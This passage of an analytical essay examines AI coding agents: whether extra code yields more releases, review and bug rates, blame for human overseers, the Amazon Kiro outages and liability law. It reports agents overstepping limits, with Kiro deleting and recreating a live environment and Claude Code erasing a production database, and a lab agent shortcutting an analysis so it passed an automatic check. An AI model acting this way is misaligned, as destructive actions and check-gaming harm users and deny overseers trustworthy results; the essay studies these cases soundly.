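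With all three, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, pull requests by about 150%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%. The release figure excludes agents that work alone, because they can't publish releases. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, which is the fairer figure to compare with releases.

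The researchers explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage delivers A times as much as before and human effort stays the same, the stage's own output is multiplied by

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the weight on the previous stage's output, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. A σ above 1 would mean that plentiful code could largely replace human effort. The estimate is 0.25, so ρ is −3 and code and human effort are strong complements, a bit like cars and drivers.

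If AI delivers ten times as much code to a stage and both inputs have equal weight, output rises by only about 26% ((0.5 × 10⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26).

The equal weights are illustrative. The researchers' data best fit a weight of 0.75 on the previous stage, which gives a gain of about 59%. With either weighting, even unlimited code would add almost nothing more, because the fixed human effort caps the gain. The losses also compound across the model's five later stages, so with the fitted values, ten times as many lines of code would lead to only about 9% more releases.

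If human effort rose by a factor of 1.5, as the number of reviewers did at the company, output in the equal-weights example would rise by 89% instead of 26%.

Demirer and colleagues rightly call their estimates suggestive. They fitted the two values to the autocomplete results alone and assumed they were the same at every stage. For agents that work alongside developers, the model predicts only about a third of the actual gains in files, commits and pull requests, presumably because these agents also help with later stages.

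The model also doesn't show that review is the bottleneck, because testing, design decisions and coordination all need human effort too. Releases are an imperfect measure of finished work, since a team that publishes every month will still have twelve releases a year even if each contains twice as many improvements. Some of the extra code may also come from experiments nobody meant to publish.

Evidence from app stores supports the broader point that more code doesn't mean proportionally more useful software. The number of new apps grew in three of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't grow in any of the four.

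### Who receives the extra work

Experienced engineers probably do much of the extra reviewing, since it requires knowing how a change might affect the rest of the system. He et al. cite earlier research which found that AI-assisted output concentrates maintenance on a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. They don't report review load by seniority themselves, but they found that AI raised output by similar proportions for junior and senior engineers, and by about 86% for managers. Many managers had written little code before, so colleagues now have to review managers' pull requests too.

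Open-source maintainers decide which outside contributions their projects accept, but they can't control how many arrive. Agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub by June 2026, according to company figures cited in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026).

Most pull requests by coding agents may never take up a reviewer's time. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 of them and found that 61% received no review and that people took part in reviewing only 16%. In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, a person reviewed about 30% of the agents' and 31% of the humans', so the findings don't show that maintainers neglect agents' work in particular. However, about a quarter of people's comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% on human-written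 ones.

Maintainers call low-quality AI contributions "AI slop". Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop. They found 1,786, and the monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July. But only 76 repositories had any, and two accounted for 42% of the total.

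The true number is surely higher, because the search found only pull requests with words like "slop" in the title or a label, and a busy maintainer may close a bad contribution without labelling it. Still, the typical marked pull request seems to take little effort to reject. The median one added 33 lines and drew one comment, and maintainers usually closed such requests within three days. The burden seems severe for a few projects and light for most.

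Some of those projects have restricted contributions. In January 2026, the maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws after a flood of poor AI-generated reports. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for. GitHub now lets projects limit pull requests from outsiders or turn them off.

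These defences protect maintainers but disadvantage honest newcomers. Rahman and colleagues summarise a study by Afroz and colleagues of 294 repositories, where the merge rate for work from one-time contributors fell about 18% below its expected level. Worse contributions may explain some of that fall.

Automated review can attract more work for maintainers. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers whose projects began using GitHub's AI reviewer with 1,902 whose projects didn't. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each. Human contributions jumped in the first month and later fell below the comparison group's level, while bot contributions kept growing.

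The AI reviewer may not have caused all of this, since projects may have adopted it because they expected a busy period. Most of the bots were also simple programs that follow fixed rules, for instance to update a software library, and AI agents accounted for only 1.7% of pull requests. The study is therefore weaker evidence about agents' code than about what happens when reviewing seems to get easier.

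Failures that reviewers miss may fall to on-call engineers, who respond when software breaks. The most alarming figures on these failures come from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. According to Osmani, it reported that incidents per pull request rose by 243% as companies went from low to high AI use. It also reported that median time in review rose by 441% and the number of pull requests merged without review rose by 31%.

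These figures are weaker evidence than the academic studies. Faros profits when managers worry about problems that its product measures, and the companies in its data are not a random sample. It compared each company's periods of lowest and highest AI use without a control group, so anything else that changed between those periods could have contributed to the differences. A percentage rise also means little without a starting point. A 31% rise could take the share of unreviewed changes from 10% to 13% or from 50% to 66%. The same caution applies to similar figures from LinearB, which also sells engineering analytics.

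Even a careful vendor's numbers are easy to misread. GitClear, a third such company, found that daily AI users produce about four times as much code as non-users but only about 12% more than they had produced a year earlier. The fourfold gap compares different people, and much of it may have existed before they used AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters were already far more productive than their coworkers before they started using AI. This undercuts Osmani's conclusion that teams get four times the code for about a tenth more value.

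### How much did the lost review matter?

People now read a smaller share of the code, and the obvious measures of quality look stable. Failures that those measures don't detect may be accumulating, or the reviews people stopped doing may have been catching very little.

The best evidence of accumulation comes from *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026), which tracked individual lines of code in 182 open-source projects for up to 13 months after the merge. Later changes altered or removed agent-written lines about as often as human-written ones overall, but agent-written lines needed corrections at a 49% higher rate. That estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 5% to 112%. Agents' changes also introduced 1.5 times as many possible security weaknesses per line as human changes, counting only those an automatic scanner rated as severe.

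People made more than half of the bug fixes to agent-written code, and agents made the rest. When agents had written a larger share of a project's code, corrections made up a larger share of people's work the following month.

Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones. The difference is only 1.3 percentage points, but it matters more as developers change more code. At the company that was trying to double its output, the average developer went from changing about 5,200 lines a month to about 12,500. If the open-source rates applied there and agents wrote all of the later code, the number of lines from each month's work that needed a bug fix within six months would rise from about 140 to 500 per developer, while the revert rate could stay flat.

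Xia and Miller also found that in projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review, agent-written code had a higher rate of later changes relative to human code. Each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed pull requests was associated with about a 6% higher relative rate. This is weak evidence that review prevents failures, because the measure counts all later changes, not only bug fixes, and projects that skip review may also be careless in other ways.

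But much human review was never very thorough. At the company, people approved half of all pull requests without a comment even before the surge. Osmani reports that only 16% of pull requests at Anthropic received a substantive review before Anthropic introduced its own AI reviewer. Anthropic sells that reviewer, so it has a reason to make the earlier reviews look bad.

Even when reviewers write comments, these are usually not about bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected review discussions from popular open-source projects to build a test for AI reviewers. They filtered out trivial and rejected comments, then sampled 8,639 of the remaining discussions. Only 865, or one in ten, identified a bug that met their criteria. Many of the others were about style, naming or reorganising the code.

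The test suggests that AI reviewers can replace much of this bug-finding. The best one, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the merge and 64.2% of a separate set that people had found only after the merge.

These results have limits. Every pull request in the test contained a known bug, and the researchers checked only whether the AI reviewer found it, not how many false alarms it raised. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where finding bugs more often required knowledge of the wider system. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 1.02 million pull requests from real projects, linked AI agents' participation in reviews to faster decisions but not to better review quality.

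If the company's people had kept commenting on 39% of pull requests, they would have commented on about 121 of the 310 in the table, instead of 65. If each of those 56 additional reviews had a one-in-ten chance of finding a bug, they would have found about six bugs, as a rough estimate. The best AI reviewer in February 2026 caught just under half of the bugs in the open-source test. At that rate, about three of the six would get through, or roughly one for every 100 pull requests. A model as good as Opus 5 would miss only one or two of the six, and might catch others that people would have overlooked.

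So the second explanation is probably more accurate for ordinary bugs. Most of the lost reviews would have found nothing, and AI reviewers now catch many of the bugs that the rest would have found. But the failures that still get through are likely to be those that take knowledge of the whole system to catch, and the number of changes that could contain them has tripled.

Bug counts also don't measure the other purpose of review, which is to teach a second person how the new code works. Even when a reviewer found no mistakes, at least two people could repair the code later. When an agent writes a change and an AI tool approves it, there may be nobody who understands it, and the engineer who has to fix it during an outage will be reading it for the first time.

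## Blame: when the nearest person answers for the system

An engineer who has to repair unfamiliar code during an outage may also be blamed for the outage, especially if they approved the change. Blame can damage a person's reputation or lose them their job. It also affects what the organisation fixes, because a company that decides one engineer was careless may replace them and leave the system unchanged for the next one.

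### What a moral crumple zone is

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses it as a metaphor for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming the person protects the technology's reputation.

Elish built the idea on well-known accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. A relief valve then jammed open, and backup water couldn't get through because someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier. The control room didn't show the closed valves or the level of cooling water, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than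 a third of the reactor's core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error, although managers had known about the clogging for weeks.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. The stall warning stopped when the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and sounded again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response. All 228 people on board died. Airbus had already begun to replace that type of sensor, but American news reports focused on the pilots.

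Elish points out that an autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If a bad hand-over then causes a crash, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

In 2018 a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. The police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and that Volvo's own safety features, including automatic braking, were off whenever that software was driving.

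Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a fault. Its display showed that no dose had been delivered, so technicians gave another. Newspapers blamed the computer. The story became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones tend to form straight after a dramatic public accident. If so, a silent failure discovered months later is less likely to create one.

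These cases show that the pattern exists, but Elish chose them to illustrate it, so they can't show how common it is.

### Telling it apart from fair blame

A "liability sponge" is a person who bears the legal consequences of a failure. A person can take on this role knowingly, such as a doctor who is well paid to sign an AI system's reports and has enough insurance to cover the risk, so the term is not an exact synonym for "moral crumple zone", though writers often use it as one. A scapegoat takes the blame to protect someone else, whether or not a machine is involved. A moral crumple zone can arise without anyone intending it, because the design of the job leaves one visible person beside a system that everyone assumes is working.

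Sometimes the nearest person is at fault. A reasonable test is whether they knew enough to recognise the failure, could see what the system was doing, were able to stop it, and had enough time to act.

These match the four conditions for effective oversight in Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026: knowledge, observation, control and intervention. (Elish worked at the same institute when she wrote her paper, so the two works are not fully independent.) Being able to pause an agent doesn't help a person who can't tell when to do it. But Passi and Singh argue that companies concentrate on intervention because an approval prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

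The table applies the test to Elish's cases.

| Person | Knowledge | View | Control | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island operators | Partial | Poor: no direct reading of the water level | Yes, over the pumps | Hours |
| Air France pilots | Partial: the two junior pilots had mostly monitored automated planes | Confusing: misleading stall warnings | Yes, but neither could feel what the other was doing | About four minutes |
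| Uber safety driver | Yes | Yes, when watching the road | Yes, with the brake | Probably enough, if already watching |
| Therac-25 technicians | No | No: the machine reported no dose | They could have declined to repeat the dose | Yes |

The Uber driver comes closest to passing, so the driver probably deserved some of the blame. That doesn't make Uber any less to blame. The company had given the driver a long, uneventful watch, which people do badly, and had turned off a backup.

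It also helps to ask how other competent people would have done in the same position, because one person's carelessness explains very little when almost everyone fails. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of the testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

A person may also lack control during a failure because they gave it up earlier. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Nolan (2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev let Claude Code update a website. A small setup mistake on a new laptop led the agent to erase the live system, including years of course data, which Grigorev recovered with help from Amazon's support staff. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed the safety checks himself. He had chosen how much freedom to give the agent, so it seems fair that he blamed himself. It would be less fair to blame an employee whose manager had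 set the permissions and demanded speed.

### What overseers can see in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh did fieldwork with a team of biologists and computer scientists who were testing whether agents could do ordinary laboratory analysis. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly was close to the average, so the answer passed the automatic check, and the team found the shortcut only by reviewing the agent's steps.

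Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. If an agent moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and another that counts from one, every label can shift by one video frame. The program still runs without errors and the graph looks plausible.

Logs alone don't solve the problem. Passi and Singh describe a separate test in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. A person whose employer expects them to check dozens of such answers a day can open every log but can read very little of what the logs contain.

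The fieldwork is good evidence that an overseer can approve a bad result in good faith. It is not evidence about blame, because the researchers were studying the agents' mistakes and had no reason to punish anyone for them. They also had expertise and time that many overseers lack, so people in an ordinary workplace would probably catch fewer of these errors.

Passi and Singh want deployers to decide in advance who may halt an agent, revoke its access or demand a rerun, and to count these duties as part of that person's workload. That would also make blame easier to judge, since everyone would already know what each person had the authority to do.

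### Amazon's 13-hour outage

Amazon is a harder case because it makes an AI agent, uses it and employs the people who supervise it. In December 2025, part of its cloud business, AWS, went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported this in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's summary of that report, *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. A senior AWS employee called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable".

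Amazon replied that the cause was "user error, not AI error", as quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. By default Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. But the engineer, a spokesperson told The Stack, "was using a role with broader permissions than expected". (A role is a set of permissions that determines what someone using it can change.)

Amazon added that the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. It also denied that a second event had affected AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened in another part of Amazon.

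Amazon's argument has merit because access controls exist to limit the damage from a mistake, whoever makes it. An engineer with the same role could have deleted the same system by hand or with a faulty script, and no improvement to Kiro would have prevented that. Correcting the role's permissions helps whether the mistake comes from an engineer, a script or an agent. A company that blamed the AI might spend months improving the agent and leave the dangerous permissions in place. Consistent with this reasoning, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

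But some tools may have been more likely than others to cause the outage, even if any tool could have. Suppose that, when their role allows it, engineers wrongly delete a live system in one task in 100,000 and an agent does so in one in 10,000. Correcting the role would prevent all of these outages, so Amazon would be right about the remedy. Until then, the agent would cause ten times as many outages per task, so its judgement matters too. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That would be a good answer if Amazon published the figures to support it.

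The Decoder also cites a Financial Times report that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the user and gave them the same permissions. A role that is safe for an experienced engineer may be too broad for an agent that acts quickly and lacks context about which systems matter. If the role was too broad, the misconfiguration was partly a decision about how to deploy agents, and calling it user error is misleading.

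Too little is public to apply the full test to the engineer. "Broader permissions than expected" suggests that the engineer may not have known what the agent could delete. Nobody has published whether Kiro showed its plan, whether anyone had time to stop it, or who set up the role. The engineers reportedly chose to let the agent work without intervention, but Amazon's leaders had set a goal for 80% of developers to use Kiro every week, according to Engadget.

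Amazon's public statement resembles Elish's pattern, because Amazon blamed a user and cleared a product it sells. But the engineer fared much better than the operators Elish describes. Amazon didn't name the engineer, no report mentions a punishment, and the company changed its procedures.

### The March outages and the sign-off rule

In early March 2026, four serious incidents hit Amazon's shopping website within a week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that one six-hour incident kept customers from checking out or seeing prices. Another, on 2 March, reportedly cost 120,000 orders, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*.

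Amazon's staff prepared a document for a meeting about the outages. The Financial Times, which saw two versions, reported that the first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, and that someone deleted the mention before the meeting.

Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called this a user error too, but said its own systems had let the error have a "broader impact than it should have".

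The two accounts conflict less than the headlines implied. The document covered several months, while Amazon's reply covered a few recent outages. "AI-assisted" is also a broader category than "AI-written", since it includes an engineer typing a command on an AI tool's advice, which involves no AI-written code. The deletion remains unexplained and may have removed an embarrassing fact or corrected a mistake.

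This engineer had more control than the one in December, because the agent only gave advice. The engineer could have checked the wiki if the tool showed where the advice came from and the page looked out of date. Other people had left the page uncorrected and built systems that let one mistake spread.

The most disputed detail is a reported sign-off rule, which Amazon says does not exist. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *'Proceed with caution'* that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the website's infrastructure, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes.

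Both could be nearly right. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. That rule would cover AI-assisted changes even if it weren't specific to AI.

A sign-off rule like the one reported could create a moral crumple zone or prevent one, depending on how much time the reviewer has. Suppose a senior engineer signs off for six juniors who each submit five AI-assisted changes a day. At 15 minutes each, the 30 changes take seven and a half hours to review. If the senior can spare only an hour, each change gets two minutes, and the company has someone to blame for a failure but little protection against it. If the senior has enough time and real authority to refuse changes, they can catch mistakes, and it is fair for them to share the blame for those that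 get through.

Experienced engineers may have little time to spare. In a 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, reported by Nolan, nearly 30% of senior developers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time AI had saved them, compared with 17% of junior developers.

### How people divide blame in experiments

Elish's claim is partly about psychology, so researchers can test it by describing a failure and asking people whom they blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five such experiments with British and American participants. In each story, hacking empties people's bank accounts, but the roles of the human and the AI vary. About 50 to 80 people read each version and rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100.

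| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 47 |
| Human tells AI to make money; AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells human to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 57 |
| AI tells human to make money; human chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

People put most of the blame on whoever chose the harmful method, except when one party ordered the crime and the other carried it out. In that case they blamed the human more, whichever part the human had played. This counts against a simple version of Elish's claim, since an agent that is given a harmless goal and picks a harmful way to reach it looks like the second row, where the AI got more blame than the person.

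Blame on the user also depended on who else was in the story. When the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carries out its plans, blame for the user in the second scenario fell from 50 to 28. Ratings of the user also fell when the story included a developer who had skipped safety tests, even though the user had now left the AI unsupervised. So if a company's account of an accident mentions one engineer and leaves out whoever designed the permissions, people will probably blame the engineer more.

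*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger support for Elish. Across four experiments, 1,801 people read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loans, such as rejecting applicants unfairly. The story didn't reveal which member had caused it. Some participants read that both members were human, and others that one was an AI.

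People held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI. This happened even when they imagined being that human, although people usually try to avoid blame. The study's explanation is that an AI seems less free to choose, so people infer that the choice was the human's. It found no evidence that doubts about whether AI has a mind caused the effect.

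Accepting responsibility in an imaginary bank has no real consequences, so a real employee might be less willing to do it. The researchers also didn't register their plans in advance, which leaves more room for chance findings, but chance is unlikely to explain the same effect in all four experiments.

The two papers largely agree that people blame whoever seems free to choose. People blame the AI when a story shows it choosing something harmful, but lean towards blaming the human when the story leaves the choice unclear. Real failures are usually unclear at first, which fits Elish's observation that moral crumple zones form soon after an accident.

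Earlier results with cars are mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) summarises a study by Awad and colleagues, in which people blamed the automated driver less when it and a human driver sharing the car had both made a mistake. A study by Franklin and colleagues found more blame for automated drivers in every situation it tested. The shared-control case is closer to the accidents Elish describes.

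None of these experiments tests Elish's central claim that people blame an overseer who could not have prevented the failure. Researchers could test this by describing the same accident to every participant and varying only whether the overseer could see the problem and had time to stop it. Elish would be right about the psychology if participants blamed a helpless overseer almost as much. If they blamed that overseer much less, publishing what the overseer could see might be enough to remedy the problem.

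### When the AI becomes the excuse

Other writers worry about the opposite, that people will blame the AI and let the organisation behind it escape. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that saying "the algorithm decided" hides the decisions of the people who designed, bought and deployed it. An AI can't apologise, pay or change its ways out of remorse, so blaming only the AI changes nothing. Air Canada tried a similar argument when it called its chatbot a separate legal entity.

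Killoran and Park don't want people to stop blaming AI, however, because they think such complaints are useful clues. For example, "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that a deployer has taken too much control away from its staff. Their article is an opinion piece and offers no data on whether organisations learn from complaints in this way.

Their main example fits Elish's pattern better. Families of deceased patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that it used an algorithm with a 90% error rate to deny care and relied on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing. It argued that the algorithm only guided its staff and that human reviewers made every decision, whereas an insurer using AI as an excuse would have blamed the algorithm.

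Companies' interests probably explain much of the difference. A vendor wants to keep selling the product, so it benefits if the failure was the user's. A deployer that bought its agent can blame the vendor or the AI, particularly when a customer is complaining and no employee was visibly involved. Where rules or customers expect a person to make the decision, the deployer has reason to stress that a person did. Amazon both sells and uses Kiro, and its statements followed the vendor's interest. These are predictions from a handful of cases, and nobody seems to have counted how often companies give each explanation.

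A few facts about the overseer's work make either excuse easier to judge. If a company says that a person made the decision, outsiders can ask how many cases that person handled in a day, what the screen showed, and how often the person overruled the system. A reviewer who handles 200 cases in eight hours has less than two and a half minutes for each. If the company says that the AI made the decision, outsiders can ask who gave it the authority to make it.

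## Liability: who pays for the harm

The person blamed for a failure often doesn't have to pay for it. Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or accept a penalty, and courts can impose it on a company that nobody publicly blamed. An engineer whose mistake takes down a website may lose their job, but customers will normally claim compensation from the company, because employers generally have to pay for harm their employees carelessly cause at work.

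### Three ways to shift a loss

Negligence law makes people and companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, often without proof that the manufacturer was careless. A contractual indemnity is one party's promise to cover another's losses.

Suppose a housing company uses an AI agent to sort repair requests. A tenant reports a smell of gas, and the agent wrongly closes the report as a duplicate. Nobody notices until a fire injures the tenant, whose losses come to $200,000.

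The tenant could sue the housing company for negligence, and would have to prove that the company took too little care and that this caused the injury. The company might reply that it tested the agent on thousands of past requests, and the tenant might answer that no one ever looked at the gas reports the agent closed.

The tenant could also sue the vendor for selling a defective product. The vendor would probably argue that an agent that mishandles one report in 10,000 is better than the clerks it replaced, so one mistake doesn't make it defective. American courts often ask whether a safer design was reasonably available, so the tenant could point to a design that never closes a gas report without a person's approval.

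If the housing company has to pay, it may try to recover the money from the vendor under their contract. Suppose the vendor promised to cover such losses, but only up to one year's fees, or $24,000. The housing company then recovers $24,000 and bears the other $176,000. This limit doesn't bind the tenant, who never signed the contract.

### How courts have divided losses

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal made the deployer, Air Canada, bear all of a small loss. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights at full price, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

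The tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It awarded C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages for the difference between the two fares, plus interest and fees.

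Air Canada argued that its contract terms protected it, but never gave the tribunal the terms. Another company with a clear disclaimer might do better. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts.

After Uber's self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company paid the victim's family a settlement, but only the safety driver received a criminal sentence. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation.

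In Benavides v. Tesla, a Florida jury split the loss between a vendor and the person overseeing its system. Tesla's Autopilot can steer and control a car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road. In April 2019, George McGee bent down to look for a dropped phone while driving with Autopilot on. His car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people beside it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

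Tesla argued that the driver alone was at fault, partly because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. In August 2025 the jury found him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the about $129 million in compensation was $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

Tesla's total of about $243 million is almost twice the compensation the jury assigned to both parties. Punitive damages can therefore give a company more reason to prevent a failure than its share of the fault alone would. But they are unusual, and many countries rarely or never allow them.

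The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla. A coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce objected that the verdict would create a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), which describes this objection, listed the appeal as pending.

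Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That cut would reduce the total to about $170 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation.

### New rules in Europe and California

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly defines software, including AI systems, as a product. As long as the software remains under the manufacturer's control, the manufacturer can be liable for a defect introduced by a later update or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. Manufacturers can't use a contract to avoid this liability to an injured person.

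The directive also helps people who can't show how a complex system went wrong. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the claimant only has to show that this is likely. The court must then presume it, and the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

But the directive lets people claim only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and it excludes property used only for work and data used professionally. The injured tenant would be covered, but not Moffatt, whose lost refund was a purely financial loss. Companies can't claim at all, so one whose coding agent erased its customer database would not be covered. Victims of many failures by office agents will still depend on negligence law, consumer law or a contract.

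The EU's AI Act regulates human oversight directly, but only for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Ordinary coding and customer-service agents usually aren't covered. Article 14 requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

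These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Regulators can fine companies that break the rules, but the Act gives victims no right to compensation.

California took a narrower approach with AB 316, in force since January 2026. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a defendant who developed, modified or used it can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. In the gas example, the housing company couldn't escape liability by saying that the agent had acted on its own, but the tenant would still have to prove that the company was careless.

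### Can the law demand oversight that people can't provide?

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, published online by the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Htin argues that if the law requires oversight that people can't reliably provide, merely operating the system becomes a breach of duty. Laws such as the AI Act assume that a person can step in when a system goes wrong, but people trust automated systems too much, and their attention fades. In a 2016 experiment with a simulated fire, every participant followed a robot towards a blocked exit, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier.

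The psychology is largely right, as the research on rare failures shows, but the legal conclusion goes too far. Negligence law requires reasonable care, not success. Htin relies on a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which a party is negligent if it skips a precaution and

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Htin writes that when a doctor has to check patterns that only the AI can see, B approaches infinity. By this formula, however, a precaution with an infinite cost is never required, so leaving it out can't be negligent. Htin acknowledges this possibility. The likelier injustice is then that the victim gets nothing, not that the doctor is automatically liable.

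The formula also needs a correction for oversight that works only some of the time. What matters is how much the precaution reduces the probability of harm:

B < (P without the precaution − P with it) × L.

Suppose the housing company's agent closes 2,000 gas reports a year and, without any checks, one $200,000 injury would occur every 20 years, an expected loss of $10,000 a year. Having a person read each closed report takes three minutes and costs $2, or $4,000 a year in total. If the reader catches 80% of the dangerous mistakes, the checks prevent $8,000 of expected loss a year, which is more than they cost, so skipping them is negligent. If the reader catches only 10%, the checks prevent $1,000 a year, which is less than they cost, so skipping them is not negligent.

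If a $1,000-a-year program could have caught 90% of the mistakes, the housing company might still be negligent for not using it. A court that applied the formula this way would ask which safeguards work, and wouldn't accept an ineffective reviewer as proof of care.

Htin also claims that oversight laws require people to be present without ensuring that they can do the job. This is unfair to the AI Act, which requires training, authority and a system designed for oversight. It places these duties on vendors and deployers, not on the individual overseer. Some of the Act's requirements may still achieve little. For example, vendors must enable overseers to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system, but an overseer who knows this may still lack the time to check the system's work.

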